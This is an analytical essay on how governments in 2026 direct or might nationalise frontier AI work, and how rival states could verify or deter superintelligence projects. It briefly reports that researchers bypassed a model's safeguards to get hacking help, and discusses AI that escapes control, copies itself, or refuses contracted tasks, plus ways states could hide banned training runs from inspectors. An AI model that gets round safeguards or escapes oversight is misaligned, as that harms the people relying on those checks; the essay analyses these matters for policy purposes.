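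Sealing a whole company would cost more. If a government took over Anthropic and stopped all its sales, it would give up $68 billion a year in revenue at the third-quarter rate, a little over half of what the Manhattan Project's share of GDP would equal today. It would also take on commitments equal to more than three and a half years of Apollo spending at its peak. Chips that had served customers would become available for research. If half of the company's chips had been serving customers (the real share is not public), the researchers' computing power would double.

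Stopping a company's civilian sales may cost more the longer the state waits. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 per cent between the second and third quarters. If that rate held for two more quarters, stopping its sales would cost about $146 billion a year, more than the Manhattan Project's share. Growth that fast may not last, but a government that acts late will probably have more revenue to replace and more customers to disappoint.

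The state could lower the cost by sealing only the newest model and letting the company keep selling the previous one. This would work for a while, but customers would gradually switch to competitors as their models improved. The state could prevent that only by sealing the competitors' models too, which it could not do to foreign companies.

The project could speed up the work or slow it down. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling computing power might save a year. But the project would lose time moving and vetting its staff, and it would lose people who refused to come. If this delayed the work by six months, it would cancel half the gain. A year of arguments between the merged teams over whose methods to use would cancel all of it. A state that pooled chips by contract and left the researchers where they were would keep more of the gain, but its project would be less separate from the civilian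 economy.

The project could therefore separate from the civilian economy late, which makes more sense than starting apart because the state would inherit what the companies had already learned. A government that acted on the timetable in *Situational Awareness* could end sales within days and take over chips within weeks or months. Assembling a separate staff would take longer, and Congress would have to vote on the money.

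Models and methods would be the hardest to separate. The project's first model would be developed from commercial ones, and other companies would have models nearly as good. Former employees of the company that trained it would know how it was done. The state could keep later discoveries to itself, but its lead would be only what the project had learned since it was sealed off.

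## Government direction of private AI companies without a separate project

A government can avoid the burden of sealing off a project by leaving the chips, researchers and models with private companies and using its powers over those companies. The United States did this repeatedly in 2026, usually without publishing its rules first.

In this middle case the companies also keep the profits. The state influences them by deciding whether to buy from them, whom they may sell to, when they may release a model and what officials see before the release. In an emergency it can make them fill its orders first.

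Nationalisation goes further than direction because the state owns the company. Ministers can then replace the managers, stop all sales or choose the next training run, and the treasury bears any losses. A private company under direction can still sue the government or give up its business.

Ordinary regulation also differs from direction. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy 2026) distinguishes a process with published thresholds and time limits from official discretion, which depends on relationships and often on politics. For decades US export rules listed the encryption key lengths that needed permission, so a company could look up its obligations while the government kept its own testing methods secret. When officials have discretion, a company has to ask them or guess. Axios' *AI+ Government* described the Trump administration's approach in June 2026 as a "shadow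 AI policy" of interventions in particular companies.

In 2026 American officials mostly told companies to hold something back, not to build superintelligence.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission with Executive Order 14363 on 24 November 2025. He compared the mission in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project in the order's text, reprinted in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*. The Energy Secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields such as fusion and semiconductors, and 90 days to find computers for the work, including industry partners' computers. A first version of the shared platform was due to work on at least one challenge within 270 days, by late August 2026.

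The order rests on the president's authority over federal departments, and Congress controls the funding. The order doesn't compel companies to do anything. Companies take part through research agreements, and the Energy Secretary has to set policies on who owns, licenses and sells the results. The platform is meant to train models for particular scientific fields.

CoinGeek, citing the news agency UPI, reported that the mission's budget was $1 billion, half of it from Japan. Matching the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP today would take more than 100 times as much. The government could reuse the mission's secure computers and its system for vetting outside researchers in a superintelligence project, but the project would need far more money.

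### The Defense Department and Anthropic

Anthropic supplied Claude to the Defense Department for Maven and other uses, on terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the department asked the company to allow every lawful use. In late February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a few days to agree. He threatened either to label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or to invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude on the department's terms. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, pointing out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it.

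The Defense Production Act of 1950 clearly obliges companies to accept the government's orders and fill them first. It is much less clear whether the Act could force a company to make something it does not sell, such as a version of Claude retrained without its restrictions. In a 2023 executive order, President Biden used the Act more mildly, to make developers of the largest models report their training runs and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

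The department chose the supply chain label, so no court had to settle the question. It announced the decision in late February and made it formal in March. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the government usually reserves this label for foreign adversaries.

The department had relied on two legal powers, and Anthropic challenged each in a separate court. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled against the government. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her August finding that officials wanted to make a public example of the company for criticising them.

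The other court, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 for the department on 25 September. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed. The majority accepted that the company's intentions might be noble but held that the law concerns what a supplier does, whatever its reasons. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions is the kind of risk the law describes.

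The department may therefore remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work. Other federal agencies can still buy it. The ruling does not oblige Anthropic to drop either restriction, so the department did not get Claude on the terms it had asked for.

### Pre-release access and the withdrawal of two models

On 2 June 2026 the president signed Executive Order 14409, on AI innovation and security. The White House gave the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government systems, the job of deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". The NSA decides using secret tests of how well a model can attack computer systems. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

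All of this is formally voluntary, and one clause says that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence. An article in Just Security, a website on law and national security, argued that the president could not have imposed one anyway, because the order cites no statute that would allow it and the courts would quickly have blocked a licence that lacked statutory authority.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used an existing statute to apply export controls to Anthropic's Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had reportedly bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and gotten it to carry out hacking tasks it was supposed to refuse. Anthropic replied that other available models could already do the same, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter.

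Export law can apply within the United States, because giving controlled technology to a foreigner there can count as an export. The Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. The Atlantic Council reports that the company may have had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone, including Americans.

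Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, after 19 days. According to the Commerce Secretary's letter, the company had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, coordinate with the government on future models and limit Mythos 5 to approved American organisations. The two sides negotiated these terms in private. The Commerce Department often explains its export restrictions in the Federal Register, where other companies can read them, but did not do so here.

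OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 without being ordered to. On 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had requested this. According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, officials approved a general release by 8 July.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy institute, argues that the framework is now voluntary in name only, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached a similar conclusion. OpenAI could legally have refused, but it decided two weeks after Anthropic lost its best products in one evening.

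Two cases are weak evidence of a settled licensing system. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and kept it secret. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or who had access to it. Officials may now review every leading model before release, or they may step in only when something alarms them, though the difference may not matter much to a company planning a release.

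### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The White House took a gentler approach in the autumn. On 29 September the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists what each company promised:

- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use;
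- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them as well;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord has no legal force, although Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not name a common auditor or testing method. Six companies could therefore hire six auditors, who might all use different standards.

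The order renaming AI, Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed on the same day, binds only federal agencies.

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. Its other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Defense Department and the government's personnel office. He had said he would model it on the Space Force, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026), but the new body is a committee rather than a branch of the military. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that it will not work as a research laboratory.

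The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's proper role, so its report is due around the start of February 2027. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) adds that the force will examine how companies report hacks and other incidents, and how the government could respond using its existing powers. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* reports that Clayton has described AI as a national security issue and opposes a pause in development.

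Most recently, it met the six companies on 3 December to add dates to the accord, with SpaceX now representing Musk's AI business. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company agreed to form its safety team, hire its auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting on compliance by then. They set no date for the auditors to finish, and the promises remain voluntary.

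The Justice Department has its own task force. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes a memorandum of 13 October that makes the task force the department's main contact with Clayton's group and assigns it to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI. Prosecutors can punish people who misuse a model or steal its weights, but that gives them little influence over what a company chooses to train.

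### China

The Chinese state has broader powers over its companies and uses them more openly. Military-civil fusion is its policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in the mid-2010s, and in 2017 the Communist Party set up a commission under him to run it. A 2017 law requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and a 2010 law on defence mobilisation lets the state requisition civilian property in a war or emergency. A Chinese company that received an order like Hegseth's would have little hope of defeating it in court.

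It is harder to find out how often the state uses these powers on AI companies. In June 2025 a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek was helping the Chinese military and appeared more than 150 times in its procurement records. But DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, so a military supplier can build on them without asking the company. The records are therefore better evidence of military demand for the models than of DeepSeek working for the military.

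Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI to the public to follow rules on content, and services that could sway public opinion need a security assessment. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, describes this as a state veto over which AI products people can use and what those products may generate. The rules do not cover models that a company develops without offering them to the public, so a Chinese company can train a powerful model for its own use without going through this process.

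China has no publicly known project to build superintelligence, and official policy puts more weight on spreading AI through the economy. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set a target of more than 70 per cent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027. The country's scarce chips are divided among competing companies. Many of these companies publish their models' weights, which a government trying to keep a lead to itself would probably forbid.

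In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named artificial superintelligence as the company's long-term aim. If the Chinese government can direct Alibaba, it might not need its own laboratory. In December 2025, Reuters reported on a secret Chinese effort to build the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Huawei coordinated companies and state institutes across the country, and some engineers in a guarded Shenzhen laboratory worked under false names. People who knew of the effort compared it to the Manhattan Project.

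This shows both that Beijing can organise a secret national technology project and when it considers one worthwhile. China cannot buy those machines abroad, and no Chinese company could make them alone. But China already has several companies that make good AI models. A dedicated superintelligence effort would make more sense if Beijing thought these companies were falling too far behind, or that one of them was close to building something a company should not own.

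### Where each arrangement falls

The table compares these arrangements with the forms a national project could take, from a government laboratory to no project at all.

| Arrangement | Legal basis | Nearest form |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | Executive order to the Energy Department | Government site run by contractors, but for science |
| Exclusion of Anthropic from defence work | Laws on government purchasing | No project; the state acted as a customer |
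| Pre-release access | Executive order that cites no specific statute | Private companies under state direction, if they feel unable to refuse |
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export control law | Private companies under state direction |
| White House accord | None | No project |
| Super Intelligence Force | President's authority over officials | No project |
| Chinese AI companies | Laws on intelligence, mobilisation and online content | Private companies under state direction |
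| Chinese lithography effort | Not public | Consortium of companies and state institutes, but for chipmaking |

The American interventions that worked all stopped or delayed something. The Commerce Department took two models off the market within hours, and a request was enough to delay a third. The Defense Department failed when it tried to get Anthropic to supply something new. The law partly explains this, because export controls can block a transfer but cannot order a company to train a model.

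A government would need other tools to get superintelligence built. It could pay companies through multiyear contracts, as the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed, or try to compel them under the Defense Production Act, though it is unclear how far the Act reaches. Contracts seem more promising because researchers who object to an order can do the work badly or leave.

### Should the state go further?

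Some AI company leaders are sympathetic to a government project. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered questions on X at the end of February 2026 about the company's new contract with the Defense Department. He wrote that he had long thought it might be better if a government built artificial general intelligence. He thought this unlikely on the current path and called for a close partnership between governments and companies instead. When that partnership delayed GPT-5.6 in June, he announced the delay as "bad news". RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

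Some people who distrust the companies also support public ownership. Ackerman calls it a question of sovereignty, because a few rich men control what he considers a weapon of mass destruction while their companies become part of the security state. He wants to use the Defense Production Act to bring about public ownership. He would pay the owners nothing, rejecting the example of France, which paid large sums to the owners of the firms it nationalised in the 1980s.

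That authority is probably too weak. The original Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. A president who seized the companies without a new law would face a Supreme Court precedent against it. In April 1952, President Truman took over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Court ruled against him less than two months later because no statute allowed the seizure. Congress could pass such a statute for AI, but the Constitution would still require the government to compensate the owners fairly.

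A government could also extend its control by classifying AI research, without owning anything. The Atomic Energy Act already treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret, even when a private person discovers it. A similar rule for AI would probably mean stopping researchers from publishing, but American courts very rarely allow the government to block speech in advance.

Opponents of further control worry about speed and power. RANE, a risk analysis firm, warned that the limits on releases could slow American companies and help Chinese ones sell competing models abroad. There is little evidence of this so far, since the two interventions each delayed products by less than three weeks. Longer or less predictable delays would do more damage, because customers who cannot rely on a model will look for another supplier.

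The James Madison Institute argues that if government approval is the only obstacle to a company's revenue, officials can use that power to ask for concessions unrelated to safety. According to Anthropic's accounts, its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about $11.6 billion, or $127 million a day. If a fifth of that had depended on the two withdrawn models, 19 days without them would have cost about $480 million. A company facing such a loss might make many concessions that no law requires.

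This argument applies even more strongly to nationalisation, because a state that owned the company would not need its agreement. Ackerman would answer that the power already exists and that no elected official holds it now. The dispute is partly about whether a president or a chief executive is more likely to misuse a superintelligence, and people's answers may depend on which president and chief executive they have in mind.

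Several proposals would keep the companies private but replace government discretion with legal rules. The Atlantic Council wants Congress to set a clear procedure for restricting a model, since a later president can undo any executive measure. The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily if the government disclosed the decision, the company could challenge it in court, and perhaps Congress could overrule it. De Mooy wants a public list of the capabilities that would trigger a review.

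According to Ackerman, Anthropic is promoting a draft bill that would let regulators block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage. He cites this threshold as proof of the company's callousness, since it implies that smaller disasters are acceptable. But any published limit has to set a number, and Anthropic had no such limit to consult in June, when it had 90 minutes to turn off Fable 5.

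## What integration would do to verification and deterrence between states

A government can enforce limits on its own companies without outside help. When two rival states agree on a limit, each also has to check that the other is keeping to it. How hard that is depends on how separate superintelligence work is from the rest of a country's computing.

Rivals could use satellites to look for a large separate site, and inspectors at that site would see little of the country's other computing. Inspecting an integrated project would take them into commercial data centres, where banks, intelligence agencies and the armed forces may all rent chips.

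| Arrangement | What rivals could find without inspectors | Where inspectors would have to go | What else they might see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate state project | The site, its size and its power use | The project's site | Little outside the project |
| State project on rented chips | The data centre, but not the project | The commercial data centre, including the state's share | Products, customers' work, and any military or intelligence work |
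| Companies under state direction | The companies' data centres and the models they sell | All the large data centres, and probably the companies' offices | The same, plus the companies' research plans |

A treaty that banned every superintelligence project could not rely on projects being separate from the civilian AI economy. A government that meant to cheat would choose the arrangement hardest to detect, so inspectors would have to check commercial data centres anyway. Separation would help more if the treaty allowed declared projects and limited what they could do.

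### A duty to declare large training runs

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines a more modest agreement between the United States and China. Each country would have to declare in advance any training run above a certain amount of computation, and could carry it out only under monitoring. The agreement would be meant to warn each side of what the other was about to build, and would not limit the size of the runs.

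Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, thinks this could appeal to both governments if neither expected a small lead to last. A government that expected its lead to bring a lasting and decisive advantage would have little reason to warn its rival.

AI companies, cloud providers and the operators of large computing clusters would keep records that they could not secretly alter. A body run by both countries would compare reports drawn from these records with lists of each country's chips. If the figures did not match, it could ask for managed access, the procedure that chemical weapons inspectors use. To tell whether a run had stayed below the threshold, monitors might need to know:

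- how many chips a site has and how they are connected;
- how busy the chips are;
- how much data moves between them;
- what the training job itself consists of.

At an integrated site, information gathered for verification could show how quickly a country can gather computing power for an emergency, where its bottlenecks are and which sites work for its intelligence services. It could also reveal how a leading company trains its models, which is among its most valuable secrets.

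Better analysis would make cheating easier to catch, but it would also let monitors learn more from data that seems harmless. Suppose a company reports only the total hours its chips spend on training each week. If the total is low for a month and then jumps, a rival can guess that a new model is coming. Combined with satellite images and job advertisements, a year of such reports might reveal the company's whole schedule. The rival can also keep the data and analyse it again when it has better AI, so a government has to consider what the reports might reveal years later.

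Daley expects these problems to reinforce each other. A state that fears spying will hand over less data, which leaves its rival less sure that it is complying. The rival then asks for more access, which increases the fear of spying. Domestic opponents of the agreement can make this worse by treating every imaginable way of cheating as proof that verification is impossible.

Something similar happened in the talks on banning nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides negotiated over inspections. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government was prepared to accept, not a scientific finding. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required inspections.

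Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means that monitoring should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and that the monitored country should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Inspectors' promises to ignore what they should not have seen would not be enough. He cites research that measured and reduced leaks of such information in six narrow tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work against a hostile state across a whole treaty. Filterability also could not control what intelligence agencies learn from other sources.

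Arms inspectors have achieved this kind of separation before. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 used radiation detectors to distinguish one type of missile from another by measuring neutrons, with little disruption to the base. AI has no equivalent measurement yet. If the project were separate, a fence around it would partly make up for this, because there would be fewer unrelated secrets inside.

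### Where to set the threshold

Nuclear inspectors track uranium and plutonium and leave most of the economy alone. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to track large training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty on this basis for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. People could keep using existing models.

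The proposed treaty's limit on training is low because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train its R1 model, released in January 2025, according to the paper proposing the treaty. The treaty would therefore forbid companies from training even a product of that size, so it would regulate a wider range of activity than it may seem to.

The treaty would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored site. A rough calculation shows why the number is so small. If each H100 performs 500 trillion useful operations a second, 16 of them need about two weeks to reach 10²² operations, the level at which monitoring begins. The time they need to reach 10²⁴ is much longer, but it shrinks quickly as the number of chips rises:

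| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|
| 16 | About 4 years |
| 10,000 | About 2 days |
| 100,000 | Under 6 hours |

With a limit this low, inspectors would have to monitor computers in many universities, hospitals and ordinary companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends inspecting only the largest clusters, partly to protect trade secrets. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a state could evade these inspections by spreading a banned run over many smaller sites, each with perhaps 5,000 chips. A higher threshold would expose fewer secrets but make cheating easier.

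Hidden chips are the hardest problem with a low threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for AI treaties to see which measures would fail first as the threshold fell. They thought states could keep control of chips at monitored sites and track new ones, since so few factories make them, but that finding existing chips would become impossible much sooner. Satellites can reliably spot an undisguised site of more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. But they could not rule out disguised sites of 10,000 to 100,000, which would need only hours or days to complete a run that the draft treaty bans.

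There may be enough unaccounted-for chips to fill such sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Some of the rest belong to known smaller firms, but hundreds of thousands or even millions have no known owner.

A threshold also goes out of date as algorithms improve, and reasoning models can solve harder problems by spending longer on each answer, without a new training run. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some research as well. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such restrictions, aimed at secret projects, declared organisations and chips, and the spread of the technology. In an integrated industry, most of the relevant researchers work for companies, so inspectors would have to question people whose job is to develop trade secrets.

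### Checking the chips without reading the secrets

Attestation is one way to limit what inspectors learn. A chip could keep a record of the programs it runs and sign it with a secret key built into the hardware. Inspectors could then compare the record with what the company had declared, without seeing its data or model. But anyone who extracted the key could forge the record, and each country would have to trust chips that its rival might have designed.

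*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six verification approaches that states could combine, one of which is attestation. Two more use added devices, either to intercept the data moving between chips or to measure things like power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. Baker and colleagues think each approach could eventually verify compliance by itself, so a state would have to defeat all six to cheat. States could start using the human methods soon, but the technical ones need much more research, and until that is done a determined state could probably get round them.

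Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which inspectors might use such evidence. A data centre lists every job its chips have done. Inspectors check the list, partly by rerunning some of the jobs on computers that both countries trust. The data centre then has to show that the hours it has not accounted for are too few for a banned run.

Suppose a site has 100,000 H100s and inspectors have verified 95 per cent of a month's work. At the speed assumed above, the other 5 per cent could still include about 6.5 × 10²⁴ operations, more than six times the draft treaty's limit. To rule out a banned run, inspectors would have to account for over 99 per cent of the chips' time. If the limit were 10²⁶ operations, 95 per cent would be more than enough.

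Military users cause the most trouble under the lower limit. If an intelligence agency rents 5 per cent of the chips in a commercial data centre and refuses to reveal what it runs on them, inspectors cannot clear the site, even if everyone else cooperates fully.

Measuring electricity might help without exposing the work, but power readings alone leave a lot of doubt. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) explains that inspectors could reduce that doubt by running the declared jobs on their own hardware and measuring the energy used, but the agency would again have to reveal what its jobs were. Experiments are also still small. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measured only one type of Nvidia chip, including periods when it was secretly training while supposedly serving users.

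Another approach is to make the agency's chips unsuitable for large training runs. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips, for example in sets of 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow links could carry the text a model reads and writes, but not the much larger amounts of data chips exchange when training a model together. Inspectors could check the cables without reading any code.

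The restriction would work less well for reinforcement learning, because restricted chips could generate a model's attempts at tasks, which are mostly text, and send them to a training site elsewhere. It would still make a secret project harder, because that site would need unrestricted chips.

A country could also move all its military and intelligence work out of commercial data centres. Katzke and Futerman assume a similar separation when they say that a state could keep its training chips apart from the chips its armed forces use. Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI data centres alongside sensitive military facilities. Inspectors could then enter the commercial sites with much less risk to military secrets.

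But the new military sites would need rules too. If the treaty exempted them, they would be the obvious places to hide a banned run, and a site with 10,000 chips could finish one in about two days. Limited connections between the chips would reduce this danger, but less for reinforcement learning. Moving to these sites would also cost a lot. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's main cloud programme uses the same commercial infrastructure as banks and ride-hailing apps.

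### Making military uses easier to recognise

Hickey took a different approach in *The GPT Dilemma* and asked how states could make military AI easier to tell from civilian AI. He rated algorithms as the hardest part to tell apart and military hardware as the easiest. A missile can do only a few things, for example, and it costs a lot to convert it to do anything else. He drew four suggestions from the INF Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres:

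- States could agree on red lines, such as a ban on models that can copy themselves.
- They could share the results of tests on their models.
- They could use AI to analyse satellite images and other intelligence about each other.
- They could limit the weapons that armies connect to a model, instead of the model itself.

Hickey proposed a "Digital Treaty on Open Skies" to check the red lines. The original Open Skies Treaty let countries fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to photograph military forces. Under the digital version, countries would test one another's models.

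Sharing test results reveals less than sharing a model's weights or code, and it reveals almost nothing new if the model is already on sale. Military models are harder to verify this way because, as Hickey admits, a government would probably not share a result showing that its model could find a rival's mobile nuclear launchers. A developer might also have trained its model on the test questions. Even if inspectors found an approved model in a weapon, the army could replace the software after they left.

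The fourth suggestion is the most practical, because inspectors can count missiles. But it would do little about a superintelligence project, which might not be connected to any weapon until it was finished. Hickey's measures would help states judge what a rival's armed forces can do with AI today, but would be much less help in judging what a company or ministry is training.

### Deterrence by sabotage

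If states cannot verify an agreement, they might threaten to attack each other's AI projects instead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's project before it produced a superintelligence that could dominate other states or escape control, and that if every state knew this, none would gain much by starting such a project.

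The attacks would escalate in stages. A state would begin by spying and might then secretly sabotage a training run, for instance by corrupting data or making chips fail more often. If that did not work, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the cooling or power systems. Bombing the data centre would come later, and a wider war would come last.

Every step after the spying requires a target. To show how easy one would be to find, Hendrycks and colleagues use the example of the "Manhattan Project" that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended. They imagine a desert compound, visible to satellites and within reach of missiles. Burying it would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary data centre and could push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Rivals could also sabotage it during construction.

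The features that make a separate project easy to inspect would also make it easy to attack. A government worried about an attack might prefer to run its project in commercial data centres, where an attacker would have trouble finding it and would have to hurt civilians to stop it.

Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that rivals would have to tell a dangerous project from a consumer service. They hope the threat of sabotage would push states to accept inspections, since a state that proved its data centres harmless would be less likely to have them sabotaged. They suggest an AI system could do the inspecting and report only whether a site was building a dangerous new model. This would be a form of Daley's filterability, but both states would have to trust the AI inspector, and nobody has built one that they would accept.

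### Could a rival recognise the target in time?

Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers that rivals could not observe each other well enough for deterrence to work. Chips and data centres are poor guides to progress, because a new algorithm can matter more. A breakthrough might come too quickly for spies to report it, and the work might be spread over many laboratories. A spy who learns how close a rival is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it, so the rival cannot tell whether the spying is meant to monitor its progress or steal its methods.

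Arnold also worried about how frightened governments would act on poor information. A state that thinks its rival is about to attack may attack first, and the rival, knowing this, has a reason to move even earlier. In the invented example of the guarded data centres, two of the three suspicious sites were commercial. Bombing one of those by mistake could start a war, a far more serious result than the embarrassment of a false accusation.

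In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied that these dangers come from the race itself. States that feared a rival's superintelligence would spy on it and consider attacking it whether or not anyone had a theory of deterrence. Agreed stages of escalation and better inspections would make that situation less dangerous.

This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that dropping the theory would remove the danger, but it does not show that rivals could recognise the right target. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on a red line for that, drawn at AI research done entirely by AI systems. They expect such research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They add that deterrence can work without an exact line. For example, the United States has never specified which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and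 nobody has tried to find out.

Critics have questioned whether AI development has a clear line that would trigger an attack. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, points out that in nuclear deterrence it is obvious when the other side has launched an attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) identifies a further assumption, that states can detect some level of progress and stop it early enough to prevent superintelligence. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, collects arguments on both sides, including that a state might advance in small steps, none of which would clearly call for an attack.

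Integration would make small steps toward automated AI research harder for rival states to see. AI already writes most of Anthropic's code, and the company could gradually hand over more of its research to AI while still selling products. A rival would need a source inside the company or access to its computers to know when people had stopped making the decisions. Hendrycks and Khoja think this is realistic because security at most AI companies is so weak. If so, their form of deterrence depends on security staying weak, but companies and governments have strong reasons to improve it.

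Delaney estimated about a 25 per cent chance that the theory would work with the United States in the lead. He gave a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China did expect that, he gave a 60 per cent chance that it would carry out attacks serious enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and if it did, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The individual numbers are guesses, but the theory works only if all three things happen.

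### When the target also runs banks and hospitals

In early March 2026, Iranian strikes hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Kahn reports that these were probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centres. According to IBTimes UK's *Amazon AWS Data Centres Hit by Iranian Drone Strikes*, people in the Emirates woke up unable to pay for a taxi, order food or check their bank balance. EMARKETER's *Drone attacks on Middle East AWS facilities disrupt UAE digital services, fintechs* lists two large banks, Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank and Emirates NBD, among the affected companies.

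The US armed forces also use Amazon's cloud, including to run Claude for some intelligence work. An Iranian news agency said that Iran had struck the Bahrain site to find out how such centres support the enemy's military. The harm to civilians was obvious within hours, but it is not publicly known whether the strikes interrupted any American military work.

A hospital that kept its patient records in such a data centre could lose access to them during an operation, though these reports do not mention hospitals. Under the laws of war, a data centre that serves an army can be a lawful target, but the attacker has to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. That is hard to do without knowing who else uses the data centre.

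Hendrycks and colleagues recommend putting large AI data centres in remote places, as the superpowers did with missile silos. This would protect city residents if one were attacked, but not customers, since a bank would lose its computers even if they were 500 kilometres away. Delaney's advice is better because he would also keep the data centres separate from critical civilian and military infrastructure.

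Integration would make an attack on a superintelligence project more harmful and the project harder to identify. Suppose a government rates the harm from a rival's superintelligence at 100 units. It expects an attack on an isolated site to do 10 units of harm, mostly through retaliation, and an attack on a site that also runs banks and hospitals to do 60. If an attack would certainly stop a real project, it is worth making when the chance that the site contains one is above 10 per cent for the isolated site and above 60 per cent for the shared site. The government will also find it harder to become that sure about the shared site, so a threat to bomb it is less believable.

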